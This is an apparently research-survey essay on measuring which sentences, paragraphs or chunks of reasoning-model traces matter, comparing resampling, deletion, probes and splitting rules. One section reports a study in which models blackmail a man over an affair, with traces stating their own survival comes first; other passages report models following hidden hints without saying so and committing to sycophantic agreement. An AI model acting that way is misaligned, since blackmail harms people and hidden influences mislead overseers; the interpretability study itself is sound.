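Counterfactual importance depends on which replacements count as different in meaning from the original. Bogdan and colleagues tuned this decision to sentences by setting the cut-off at 0.8, the median cosine similarity between original sentences and their replacements in their data. About half of all replacements therefore count as different. If a model paraphrased itself nearly every time, the median would be higher, and a cut-off set there would still count about half the paraphrases as different.

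The median for paragraphs need not be 0.8 as well. Two paragraphs about the same problem share a lot of vocabulary, which should raise their similarity, but they also have more room to diverge. An analyst can recompute the median for each unit, which keeps half the replacements every time. But each unit then has its own standard for "different in meaning", so paragraph and sentence scores still wouldn't be on the same scale.

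The embedding model's 256-token limit is a more basic obstacle. At an average of 29 tokens per sentence, the embedding covers only about the first nine sentences of a chunk. Suppose a long replacement chunk starts with the same calculation as the original but reaches a different conclusion at the end. The two embeddings would be nearly identical, so the filter would discard the replacement as a paraphrase, even though its ending changed the answer. Scoring chunks this long requires an embedding model with a longer limit or another way to compare meanings.

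Single tokens have the opposite problem. An embedding model built for sentences has too little context to compare "8" with "9". The analyst could treat every different token as a different meaning, but then "so" and "thus" would count as different too. Sentences can also be hard to compare, since two sums that differ in one digit are nearly identical text, and an embedding model may well score their similarity above 0.8.

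The filter also removes more replacements for some sentences than for others. Computation sentences produce fewer different replacements than planning or uncertainty sentences, presumably because the numbers already on the page leave less choice about what comes next. To see what this does to the scores, let $q$ be the share of replacements that repeat the sentence's meaning, and assume that these lead to the same answers as the sentence itself. If $Q$ is the answer distribution after the other replacements, then

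$$P_{i-1}=q\,P_i+(1-q)\,Q$$

The KL divergence is convex, meaning that the divergence of a mixture is never more than the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. The part that repeats the sentence has a divergence of zero from $P_i$, so

$$I_R(u_i)\le(1-q)\,I_C(u_i)$$

If 90% of the replacements repeat the sentence, its resampling importance is at most a tenth of its counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that resampling importance may overestimate such sentences, but under the assumption above it scores them lower than counterfactual importance does.

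The higher score is noisier. With $q$ at 0.9, only ten of 100 rollouts pass the filter, so the standard error of a share near 50% is about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 if all 100 were used. A high counterfactual score for a nearly inevitable sentence could come from a few unusual rollouts, such as those where the model made an arithmetic error.

The value of $q$ also depends on the unit. The model is much less likely to repeat a whole paragraph's meaning than to repeat a single token, so more rollouts usually pass the filter for longer units. An analyst who compares scores across units should report how many rollouts each score is based on.

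*Thought Branches* also sets its cutoff at the median similarity but uses a different embedding model, so the two projects don't apply the same filter, even though they are closely related and both score sentences.

### When the removed content comes back

The meaning filter checks only the replacement sentence, so a rollout passes even if the model writes the removed idea two sentences later. A low score can therefore mean that the idea was unimportant or that it was hard to remove.

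*Thought Branches* measures these two possibilities separately. It replaces the sentence, looks for the same content later in the trace, and resamples again wherever the content returns. The number of interventions it takes before the content stays away is the sentence's resilience. The rollouts that end up without the content give a stricter score, called counterfactual++ importance:

$$I_{C++}(u_i)=D\big(P_{i-1}(\cdot\mid u'_j\not\approx u_i\ \text{for all}\ j\ge i)\,\|\,P_i\big)$$

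Here $u'_j$ is the sentence at position $j$ of the new continuation, and none of these may resemble $u_i$.

The main test uses a scenario in which a model learns of a man's affair and can threaten to expose it. The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Some traces include statements that the model's own survival comes first. These statements had the lowest resilience of any sentence type, disappearing for good after about one to four interventions. Removing them also barely changed what the model did, with counterfactual++ scores of 0.001 to 0.003, too small to distinguish from chance.

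Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email the man a threat, scored higher. This ranking by type appeared only after the researchers accounted for repetition, since ordinary counterfactual importance was roughly the same for every type of sentence. *Thought Branches* concludes that the declarations about survival are closer to rationalizations than to causes of the blackmail. That conclusion covers only the written declarations, because these scores would not detect a motive that affects the model without appearing in its trace.

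I see one real weakness in the stricter score, which is that it may select unusual rollouts.

A model is unlikely to bring up the threat again after deciding against blackmail, so rollouts without the planning content will include many where the model had already turned away from blackmail for some other reason. The missing sentence's score would then include a difference that the sentence didn't cause. Resampling step by step reduces this problem compared with discarding rollouts, but probably doesn't remove it.

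The stricter score also depends on how many units follow. Suppose, for illustration, that each later unit has a 1% chance of resembling the removed one by accident. The chance of at least one false match is then 63% over 100 later sentences, but 18% over 20 later paragraphs. The same content could therefore look more resilient when the analyst splits the trace more finely.

Researchers also need replacement sentences that the model could plausibly have written. *Thought Branches* inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for instance by expressing doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other contexts barely changed the final outcome on average, while sentences sampled from the model at that point had much larger effects. In the text right around the insertion, handwritten sentences had no effect in 24.5% of blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for sampled ones. The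 model changed its plan about equally often (65% and 67%), and most of the gap came from it acknowledging the sampled sentences more often.

### Removing several sentences at once

Repetition causes even more trouble when the rest of the trace stays fixed. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) changed one step (roughly a sentence) at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, or swapping its activations for averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, the change did not meaningfully affect whether the model could still reach the right answer. They attribute this to redundancy in the trace.

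This is consistent with the high score of sentence 13. A rollout rewrites everything after the replaced sentence, so the decimal conversion disappears unless the model generates it again. If the analyst deletes only sentence 13, the model can still copy the conversion and its result from the rest of the trace.

Nikankin and colleagues remove sets of steps to find a small core that is enough for the model to reach the answer. The core has to pass two tests. First, when the model must answer immediately after reading the core, at least four of five samples must be correct. Second, the core must be something the model might plausibly have written, which rules out a core that just states the answer. Before the search, they drop steps that reveal the answer and cut the trace at the earliest point where the model can answer. They then try removing steps one by one, starting with those ranked least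 important, and restore a step if the remaining ones fail either test without it.

They compared three rankings on five models and two sets of maths problems. A lower percentage means that the search found a smaller core.

| How the steps are ranked for removal | Size of the core, as a share of the shortened trace |
|---|---|
| Gradients | 18% to 31% |
| Random order | 22% to 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the trace | 31% to 43% |

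Random order beat Gemini's ranking in all ten comparisons and beat the gradients in one. Part of its success may come from the procedure, because the random version considers every step for removal and takes much longer to run. But if a random order finds a core almost as small as the best ranking does, a trace probably contains many different cores. Whether a given sentence is in the core then depends partly on which sentences the search removed first. Removing sets deals with redundancy, but it produces only one of several sufficient sets, which is a weaker result than a ranking of sentences.

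### Effects spread over many sentences

Some influences are too gradual for any single sentence to stand out. *Thought Branches* gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers option B. It selected 40 traces in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. It then gave the same model the opening sentences of each trace without the hint, and sampled 100 rollouts after each sentence.

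The share of rollouts with the hinted answer usually climbed gradually over the trace instead of jumping at one sentence. If it climbs by 40 points over 100 sentences, each sentence adds only 0.4 points on average, which is too small to distinguish from noise with 100 rollouts, even though the sentences together determine the answer. Larger units would make such an effect easier to detect because each would contain more of the climb.

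Another option is to keep the sentence as the unit but pool similar sentences from many traces. In a study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, *Thought Branches* generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and sampled one rollout from each sentence. It grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning and averaged the change in the interview rate across each cluster. Remarks that a previous job was more senior than the one on offer, for example, pushed the model towards rejection. Pooling gives a reliable estimate for a kind of sentence with little compute, but it can't show whether one particular sentence mattered in one particular trace.

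### Predicting sentence scores from activations

Rollouts take a lot of compute even at the sentence level, so several groups have trained probes to predict importance directly. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. After training, it needs only a forward pass over the trace. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) reports that probes can identify the sentences that score highly under resampling, with many orders of magnitude less compute.

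*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) covers a narrower task, using over 10,000 rollouts from a distilled reasoning model to find sentences that commit the model to agreeing with the user. Its probes recognized these sentences with 84.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A second set of probes predicted the strength of the commitment, accounting for 74% of its variance. Sentences that anchored correct reasoning were harder to recognize, so the 84.6% figure may not apply to important sentences in general.

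Nikankin and colleagues' probes predict whether a step belongs to the core or is removable, with about 80% to 84% accuracy on balanced data. Without the preceding text, accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 20 points for most models, which suggests that a step's importance depends on what the trace already contains. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached at most 60% accuracy when given the full trace.

That comparison favors the probes a little. The researchers trained the probes on thousands of labelled steps but gave Gemini only instructions. They also left out steps of middling importance, which makes the task easier, and reported the best accuracy from any stage of training. They split the labelled steps between training and testing but don't say whether they kept each problem's steps together. If steps from one trace appeared in both sets, the probes could have had an advantage on familiar problems. Text classifiers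 trained on the same labels are a fairer comparison. They also did worse than the probes, but by a smaller margin than Gemini.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes two self-checking steps in a geometry solution that look equally important but differ in their effect on the answer. In the same paper, models fine-tuned to identify consequential steps from the text did reasonably well on incorrect solutions but poorly on correct ones. Reading a trace therefore seems to be a poor way to find its important sentences, at least when the answer is correct.

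Probes can also locate the point after which further reasoning no longer matters. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) measured the model's support for each answer at the end of every step. The model often moved from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the trace ended. Probes could detect the stable stage from activations, and stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Like forced-answer importance, the method relies on the model's leading answer at each step, so it may also overlook plans.

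*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* goes further and argues that if activations predict the importance scores, the scores probably reflect the model's computation rather than how researchers measured them. This doesn't quite follow, because activations also contain information about a sentence's wording, length and position, which a probe could use to predict a measurement artifact. Nikankin and colleagues checked for this with their own labels and found that length, position and other surface features predicted importance much less well than the probe did. But their labels come from removing steps, so the check doesn't cover scores from rollouts.

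These results also don't show that the sentence is the right unit. The probes learn from labels that researchers computed for sentences or similar steps, and they would probably learn something from paragraph labels too. Averaging activations over a paragraph takes no extra work, but training a probe to predict paragraph importance requires new labels, which means rerunning the rollouts or removals for paragraphs.

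## Scoring paragraphs and semantic chunks

A calculation and the remark that introduces it are often in separate sentences. Analysts who want to keep whole pieces of reasoning together therefore use larger units, which also reduces the number of rollouts or deletions needed. No punctuation mark shows where a piece of reasoning ends, so the analyst has to choose a rule for finding the boundaries. Some rules use only the text, while others use the model's probabilities or attention, and different rules can divide the same trace into quite different units.

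### Blank lines

The simplest splitter cuts wherever the model leaves a blank line. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) call defining a reasoning step a non-trivial problem and split at a fixed delimiter because that is the most common practice. Common practice is a weak argument for a unit, but using the same delimiter makes studies easier to compare.

Splitting at blank lines needs no second model, never changes the text and gives the same units every time. It works while the model is still writing, and in a rollout the replacement paragraph ends at the next blank line.

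The main objection is that blank lines partly reflect page layout. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) includes a solution in which a small Qwen model puts blank lines around its equations, splitting a single simplification into at least five paragraphs. The first is only "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", and the equation comes in the next. If an analyst deletes that first paragraph, the equation is still there, so the paragraph's score will probably be close to zero. That score may be correct for those seven words, but the analyst learns little from it about the step they belong to.

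Paragraphs in reasoning traces can be short. Xiong and colleagues report that most open reasoning models produce more than 150 paragraphs per trace, each with about 30 tokens. The sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 29 tokens. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but switching from sentences to paragraphs may not make the units much longer.

### How often a paragraph mixes purposes

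Paragraph scores are easier to interpret if most paragraphs do only one thing. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide the best figures on this in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*. They labelled 277,534 paragraphs of mathematical reasoning with 17 categories of mental process, such as deduction, strategic planning and self-monitoring, and allowed more than one label per paragraph. Exactly one category applied to 82.2% of paragraphs, two applied to about 16%, and more than two applied to about 2%.

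They then split a random sample of 100 traces both ways.

| | Paragraphs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Units per trace | 111.7 | 182.3 |
| Units with a single category | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| Mixed units per trace (calculated) | about 30 | about 20 |

Splitting paragraphs into sentences adds about 71 units per trace and leaves about ten fewer mixed units. The average paragraph contains 1.63 sentences, consistent with the short paragraphs Xiong and colleagues describe. Purity in this sample is nine percentage points below the figure for the whole corpus, so the 82% figure may not apply to a new set of traces.

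These figures describe a paragraph's labels, not its effect on the answer. A paragraph with one label can contain two deductions that move the answer in opposite directions, and a paragraph with three labels may have no effect. Purity also tends to favour small units, since shorter text has less room for a second purpose. It also doesn't show when a unit is too small to mean much, so the seven-word paragraph above could easily count as pure.

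People labelled only 9,841 of the paragraphs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest. Agreement between the two was good overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.811 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Kappa fell to 0.594 when every category counted equally, mostly because of disagreements over rare categories. The human annotators worked by correcting labels the model had already filled in, which may have biased them towards the model's judgements. The percentage of paragraphs that count as pure also depends on the categories, because merging the 17 into five groups could raise it but not lower it.

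Splitting paragraphs into sentences raised the share of deduction by 6.15 percentage points and lowered the share of information organisation by 3.34. A long derivation is one paragraph but many sentences, so it counts for more after the split. In studies that report importance by type of unit, a category's total or average can therefore change even if the reasoning and its labels stay the same.

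### Marker words

Another rule uses a fixed list of words that often signal a change of direction and starts a new unit at each one. According to Ielanskyi and colleagues, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) divide traces into "subthoughts" this way, using words such as "Wait" and "But".

This takes little more work than splitting at blank lines, and it keeps an explanation together with its equation however the model lays them out. Readers would also recognise each unit as one attempt or one check. The boundaries are likely to fall where the model could plausibly have continued differently, since "wait" and "however" were among the words with the highest average entropy in Wang and colleagues' data.

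The list of words is the weak point. A list with only "Wait" and "But" misses a new approach that opens with "Alternatively", and it cuts at every "But" that only qualifies the previous remark. Restricting matches to the start of a sentence removes some of these errors. Models also differ in which words they use, so a list that suits one model may find few boundaries in another's traces. If a trace goes straight through a problem without any of the listed words, the whole trace becomes one unit.

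In a rollout, a replacement unit ends at the next marker word, but a rollout that goes smoothly may not contain one. The replacement then runs to the answer, and the analyst compares a single step with a complete solution.

Ielanskyi and colleagues object that keyword rules are inherently anthropomorphic, because using them means assuming that a model's reasoning divides where a person's would. This objection matters more to an analyst who wants units that match the model's decision points than to one who wants readable units.

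### Merging by entropy

Ielanskyi and colleagues' own splitter, part of their RREDCoT method, combines keywords with entropy. It begins with many small pieces and merges them:

1. Cut the trace at generic keywords, such as the newline character.
2. Add up the entropy of the tokens in each piece.
3. Find the two neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy and merge them.
4. Repeat until the number of pieces reaches a set limit.

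For example, suppose six lines have total entropies of 4, 1, 2, 9, 3 and 8, and the limit is three units. Lines 2 and 3 have the lowest combined entropy of any adjacent pair, so they merge first, leaving 4, 3, 9, 3 and 8. The first two pieces then merge into one with 7, and the last two into one with 11. The final units are lines 1–3, line 4 and lines 5–6, with totals of 7, 9 and 11. The uncertain fourth line stays on its own because the more predictable lines next to it merge with other lines first.

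RREDCoT distributes a training reward over a trace, so it needs boundaries where the model could plausibly have continued in different ways. Starting from keywords is meant to avoid the synonym problem. The analyst also chooses the number of units directly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used at most 40 in one experiment and at most 120 in another.

The splitter adds entropies instead of averaging them, so length affects the result. A hundred tokens with an entropy of 0.05 each have the same total as five with an entropy of 1 each. The splitter therefore treats a long routine calculation the same as a short uncertain remark, and short lines tend to merge early.

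This kind of merging suits rollout scores better than deletion scores. A stretch that the model was almost certain to write can't shift the answer distribution by much, so merging two such stretches hides little resampling importance. But a predictable line of arithmetic may contain the number that the rest of the trace uses, and deleting it could make the later text much less likely. Once the line is merged with its neighbours, the analyst can't tell that it was responsible.

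Unlike the two text-based rules, the hybrid needs the model's token probabilities, so two models can split the same text differently. Ielanskyi and colleagues don't compare it with a simpler splitter, so their training results don't show whether merging by entropy is better than cutting at blank lines.

### Shifts in attention

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Aware KV Cache Compaction for Reasoning via Adaptive Attention Matching*, look for places where the model's attention to its earlier text changes abruptly. Their aim is to shrink the memory in which a model keeps its representations of earlier tokens, not to score reasoning, but the splitter would work for attribution as well. For each token $j$ they compute $\bar{\alpha}_j$, the mean attention it receives from a window of the most recent tokens. They place a boundary where the change between neighbouring tokens is more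 than twice the median change:

$$|\bar{\alpha}_j-\bar{\alpha}_{j-1}|>2\cdot\operatorname{median}_k\,|\bar{\alpha}_k-\bar{\alpha}_{k-1}|$$

The idea is that a passage the model still uses will get more attention than the abandoned attempt next to it, whatever the layout. But the threshold is quite permissive. If the changes followed an exponential distribution, a quarter of all positions would exceed twice the median, and the average unit would be only four tokens long. An analyst would have to merge these short units into chunks, and the merging rule would then determine many of the boundaries.

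The boundaries also depend on which tokens are in the recent window. Liu and colleagues recompute them each time they compress the memory, so the same early passage can be split differently as the trace grows. In a finished trace, the window would cover the conclusion, and the boundaries would reflect what the model attends to at the end. If the analyst also scores the units by attention, the split will exaggerate the contrast between neighbouring units, because it cuts where attention jumps.

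The evidence doesn't favour this extra complexity. With Qwen3-4B on 30 competition problems, splitting at blank lines and splitting at attention shifts both gave 60.0% accuracy after compression, and fixed blocks of 256 tokens gave 56.7%. That difference is one problem, which is too small to rank the three splitters. Finding attention shifts also takes longer, at 45 milliseconds compared with 2 for blank lines.

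### One purpose per chunk

The remaining approach is to have a language model divide the trace by meaning. Xiong and colleagues give the model three rules:

- Unified purpose: each chunk serves one clear objective, such as setting up an equation or carrying out a self-contained calculation.
- Logical cohesion: the lines of a chunk follow one another without interruption, and a new chunk begins when the focus shifts.
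- Clear transition: a new chunk begins when the work enters a new phase, for example when it moves from solving to checking.

Xiong and colleagues used these rules to make training data. A small Qwen model wrote solutions to 20,000 maths problems, and Llama-3.1-70B made eight attempts to divide each correct solution into chunks. The researchers kept only the attempts that reproduced the solution exactly and followed the required format, then fine-tuned the small model on them so that it marked its own chunks as it wrote.

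The fine-tuned models produced fewer, longer units. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average solution went from 9.6 paragraphs to 6.0 chunks, and the average unit grew from about 72 to about 119 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average solution went from 9.9 paragraphs to 6.8 chunks. In the example above, the explanation, the equation and the algebra that follows are all in the same chunk.

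These solutions were only about 700 tokens long. Xiong and colleagues didn't test models that reason at length because of the cost, although they expect the method to be particularly useful for such models. Long traces contain abandoned attempts, repeated checks and returns to earlier ideas, so they are presumably harder to divide by purpose.

The rules also don't determine how large a chunk should be, because one objective can contain others. In the base-16 trace, setting up the sum is an objective, but it is also part of converting the number to decimal. The third rule clearly puts a boundary where the model moves on to checking its first answer, but the rules don't determine whether setting up the sum should be a separate chunk.

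For attribution, an analyst would normally have the language model split a finished trace rather than retrain the model under study. The exact-match filter is still necessary, because if the splitter rewords even one line, the analyst would score text that the reasoning model never wrote. Numbering the sentences and asking only for the numbers where chunks begin avoids this risk. Even with either precaution, two runs can split the same trace in different places, so the analyst should run the splitter several times and check how often the boundaries agree.

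A model that marks its own chunks makes rollouts easier, because every replacement chunk comes with its end already marked. But the analyst is then studying a fine-tuned model instead of the original. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on 500 maths problems (44.2% before and 44.7% after for the smaller model, 73.3% both times for the larger), but similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that the same steps matter in both versions.

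### Attribution between paragraphs

Wei and colleagues provide the most complete example of paragraph attribution. Their method, AttriCoT, estimates how much each unit influences every later unit, including those in the final answer. They split both the reasoning and the answer at blank lines. They split the prompt into sentences for maths problems and into lines for multiple-choice questions, so each answer option is a separate unit.

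AttriCoT produces the leave-one-out scores introduced earlier. It deletes each unit in turn, measures the mean log probability of every later unit, and fits a linear equation for each target unit $u_t$:

$$S_t=\gamma_t+\sum_{i<t}\beta_{i,t}\,z_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the mean log probability of the target, $z_i$ is 1 if unit $u_i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\gamma_t$ is the predicted $S_t$ when all earlier units are missing. The coefficient $\beta_{i,t}$ is the influence of $u_i$ on $u_t$. It is positive if the earlier unit makes the later one more likely.

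Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trace has a one-sentence prompt and three paragraphs. The tokens of the third paragraph have a mean log probability of −0.20 in the full text. This falls to −0.50 without the first paragraph and to −1.30 without the second, so the influences are 0.30 and 1.10. The same deletions also show how the other paragraphs depend on what came before:

| Deleted unit | Influence on paragraph 1 | Influence on paragraph 2 | Influence on paragraph 3 |
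|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Paragraph 1 | – | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Paragraph 2 | – | – | 1.10 |

An influence of 1.10 means that deleting the source makes each target token about a third as likely, as a geometric average. Three deletions and one pass over the full text give all six scores.

Each coefficient measures a direct effect, because the text between the two units stays in place. If paragraph 1 contains a plan that paragraph 2 carries out and paragraph 3 uses, most of the plan's effect on paragraph 3 goes through paragraph 2 and doesn't appear in the 0.30. An analyst can't recover this indirect effect by multiplying the coefficients along the path, although that works in many linear causal models. The 0.60 describes how likely paragraph 2 is, while the 1.10 describes what happens when paragraph 2 is present or missing.

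The equation also assumes that effects add up, so it can't represent two paragraphs that contain the same intermediate result and can substitute for each other. Wei and colleagues tried a version called AttriCoT-2x, which also deletes randomly chosen pairs and takes twice as many passes. With 100 units, it tests about 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so it will usually miss a given pair of duplicates. Wei and colleagues list both the linear equation and the simple deletions among the method's limitations.

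### Merging paragraphs to meet a cap

Wei and colleagues cap each trace at 100 reasoning units. If a trace has $T > 100$ paragraphs, they are grouped into 100 units, each containing $T/100$ paragraphs rounded either down or up. For example, 140 paragraphs become 60 units of one paragraph and 40 units of two. Where either size is possible, the rule picks the one that spreads the characters more evenly over the units, so short paragraphs are more likely to be merged. The rule ignores what the paragraphs contain, so a merged unit may hold the end of one attempt and the start of the next, or a mistake together with its correction.

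The cap on reasoning units is necessary only for the evaluation, which computes a separate perturbation curve for each target. For a five-sentence prompt and 100 reasoning units, attribution takes about 105 deletions, while testing the ranking takes about 1,090 passes. With 140 units, attribution would take about 145 deletions and the test about 2,090 passes. An analyst who only wants the scores can usually leave the paragraphs unmerged.

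The cap also makes unit size depend on trace length. In Chen and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged about 139 paragraphs, while those of MiniMax-M2, a newer model, averaged 431. A 431-paragraph trace would be divided into 69 units of four paragraphs and 31 of five. Comparing the two models under the same cap would then partly mean comparing single paragraphs with groups of four or five.

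### How well AttriCoT's rankings perform

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets. They measured the area under the perturbation curve, which is larger when removing the top-ranked units makes the target less likely. The closest competitor was the masking method from *Thought Anchors*, which they adapted to delete units and to use the same paragraphs as AttriCoT. The main remaining difference is that AttriCoT measures log probability after each deletion, while the masking method measures KL divergence.

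The masking method exists in two versions, because the original paper describes a logarithm that its authors' code leaves out. Wei and colleagues report gains of up to 15–30% over the masking method on GSM8K. The version without the logarithm performed better, so it is the fairer comparison. These are AttriCoT's gains over it, calculated from the published areas:

| Dataset | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
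|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 18% | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 13% | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 14% | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science) | 12% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, where the masking method was ahead by about 0.2%. AttriCoT-2x improved the area on GSM8K by less than 1%.

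The test favours AttriCoT by design because both measure how far the target's mean log probability falls when units are removed. AttriCoT scores each unit by deleting it alone and ranks the most damaging deletion first, so no other ranking can produce a larger fall on the first removal. Only the later removals test whether these single-unit scores still identify the right units once others are missing. If this advantage explained the whole gain, the gain should shrink in long traces, where the test removes more units. It does shrink on ZebraLogic, but GPQA traces are also long and show some of the largest gains. The results are good evidence that AttriCoT predicts the effect of deletions, but weaker evidence that it finds the paragraphs that matter in any broader sense.

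Asking a language model to rank the units worked much worse than AttriCoT. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's area was 41% to 131% larger than the best prompted ranking's, depending on the model. Some of the prompts even included a worked example with AttriCoT's ranking as the answer. Another method needs less compute because it suppresses attention in one layer and estimates the effect on the output from there. It reached only 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's area.

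All the methods ranked the same paragraphs, so none of these results show that paragraphs are better units than sentences or chunks.

### What the influence scores show

The matrices show how a paragraph's influence changes with distance, which a single score per paragraph can't. On average, a paragraph's influence on later ones falls quickly over the next few paragraphs and then levels off into a long tail. To compare paragraphs at different positions, Wei and colleagues give more weight to influence on nearby paragraphs, because a plain average inflates the scores of the last paragraphs.

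The prompt's influence is high at the start of the trace, falls as the model builds on its own text, and rises again somewhere between 50% and 80% of the way through. The second peak comes later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the question to check an answer it has just reached, but they haven't yet tested this explanation.

Average scores also tend to be lower when the output has more units. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the mean influence was 0.21 on GSM8K, which has the shortest traces, and 0.03 on GPQA. A single threshold for "important" therefore doesn't suit traces with very different numbers of units.

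### Rollouts on larger units

Deletion scores for large units take little compute, but they don't replace rollouts, because a paragraph that makes the later text more likely doesn't necessarily make a correct answer more likely. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared several methods on the same units, using one trace per MATH-500 problem and at most 40 units per trace. Deletion took about half a GPU-hour for the whole dataset, while 20 rollouts per boundary took about 80. The deletion score, which measured a unit's effect on all later text, correlated strongly with a gradient score. The rollout scores agreed better with RREDCoT, which takes the correct answer into account.

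Chen and colleagues used rollouts to score how necessary each paragraph was. They replaced a paragraph with a corrupted or incompatible one, let the model continue from there, and gave the original a high score if previously correct solutions now repeatedly failed. Pruning the traces of ten questions according to these scores raised the average score of the remaining paragraphs from 0.41 to 0.88. Part of this rise is automatic, since removing low-scoring paragraphs raises the average. The model also would not have written the corrupted paragraphs itself. If it corrects the error, the original paragraph gets a low score even if the solution depended on it.

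## Splitting LaTeX, code and arithmetic without cutting a computation in half

Sentence and paragraph splitters cut text at marks such as full stops, line breaks and blank lines. In prose, these marks usually fall between ideas. A trace on a maths problem also contains decimals, equations and code, which use the same marks for other purposes, so a splitter built for prose may cut a calculation in half or join several together. The scoring method still gives every piece a score, and a bad cut can't be detected from the scores alone.

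### Common failures

All the inputs in this table are invented, and ⏎ stands for a line break.

| Text | Bad split | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| `It weighs 3.5 kg.` | `It weighs 3.` and `5 kg.` | The weight gets two scores, neither of which is for 3.5 |
| `Dr. Lee has 4 pens.` | `Dr.` and `Lee has 4 pens.` | An extra unit with almost no effect lowers the average score |
| `1. Add the digits.` | `1.` and `Add the digits.` | The first score measures the decision to write a list |
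| `5! = 120` | `5!` and `= 120` | Deleting the first unit leaves half an equation |
| `6×16 = 96⏎6×1 = 6⏎The sum is 102.` | One unit, if the splitter cuts only at full stops | Three results share a score |
| `$$⏎x = 6×16⏎⏎= 96⏎$$` | `$$ x = 6×16` and `= 96 $$` | Deleting either unit leaves a formula with only one delimiter |
| `def f(n):⏎  t = n*2⏎⏎  return t` | `def f(n): t = n*2` and `return t` | Deleting the first unit leaves a return statement with no function |
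| `4×8 = 32, 32+5 = 37, 37×2 = 74` | One unit | The score can't show which step mattered |

LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use for formulas, doesn't allow a blank line inside a display formula. A model can still put one there, because nothing compiles its trace.

Cutting too often harms deletion scores most, because deleting a fragment such as `5!` leaves broken text, just as deleting a single token can. Rollouts are more robust. One that starts after `It weighs 3.` gives a valid measurement of the digit 3, although the analyst probably wanted the whole weight. The meaning filter for counterfactual importance is less reliable because the embedding model compares only fragments such as `5 kg.` and `8 kg.`

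To force an answer, Bogdan and colleagues add a sentence that begins "Therefore, the final answer is". If the boundary falls inside an open formula or code block, that sentence becomes part of the formula or program, and the model may give a different answer because of the formatting.

Cutting too rarely leaves the text intact but hides detail. If a correct and a wrong calculation are on the same line, their effects may partly cancel.

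PyPI's *Sentences*, a Python package designed for sentence analysis in the style of Bogdan and colleagues, handles some simpler cases. It correctly splits a short text containing "Dr. Smith" and "$3.50" into three sentences. Its documentation gives only prose examples, so an analyst would still have to test it on equations and code.

Sentence-splitting rules that are reasonable for prose can fail in mathematics. The general sentence splitter in LangExtract, a text-processing library, ends a sentence at any full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, except in abbreviations on its list, so it separates `5!` from `= 120`. It also ends a sentence at an ellipsis, so it would cut the series `2 + 4 + ... + 20` in two.

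Its rule for line breaks gives even odder results with equations. A new line starts a new sentence unless it begins with a lowercase letter, so the splitter keeps "So the value is:" together with a next line that reads `x = 96`, but separates it from one that reads `X = 96` or `6×16 = 96`.

A splitter's high accuracy on news articles or other ordinary prose would be weak evidence that it suits reasoning traces, because such text contains little LaTeX, code or arithmetic.

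### Bad cuts in the base-16 transcript

Bogdan and colleagues print the first 74 sentences of the base-16 trace, so readers can check the cuts in a real example. Their paper doesn't state a splitting rule, but it links to their code and rollouts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Those are a good place to start for an analyst who wants to reproduce the units. The splitter probably cut at line breaks as well as full stops, because sentences 23 to 27 have no closing punctuation.

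The clearest bad cut separates sentence 18, "So, the number is:", from the sum in sentence 19. Sentence 18 only introduces the sum, and once the model has written it, the sum is nearly certain to follow, so both units will probably have low resampling importance. The effect of deletion is harder to interpret. Without sentence 19, the text reads "So, the number is: Let me compute each term:", and any drop in the probability of later text could come from the missing sum or from the awkward join.

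Three other sentences (15, 20 and 28) also end in a colon and are separated from what they introduce. Sentence 28 allows a comparison because the model repeats the same addition later in the trace. The first time, "Now, adding all these up:" is sentence 28 and the first sum, 393216+24576=417,792, is sentence 29. The second time, sentence 55 contains both "Adding them up:" and the sum. The same addition therefore takes five sentences the first time (28 to 32) and four the second (55 to 58), presumably because the model used a line break only the first time.

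The cut also changes the labels. GPT-4o labelled sentence 28 as consolidating results and sentence 55 as computation. Bogdan and colleagues average the importance of sentences with the same label, so a line break can add a unit to one of these averages.

The addition is a single computation spread over several sentences. Sentence 29 gives 417,792, and the next three sentences each start with the previous result, adding 1536, 96 and 6 in turn to reach 419,430. Scoring each step separately makes sense if the analyst is looking for an arithmetic slip, but the whole addition is a better unit for asking whether the decimal value mattered.

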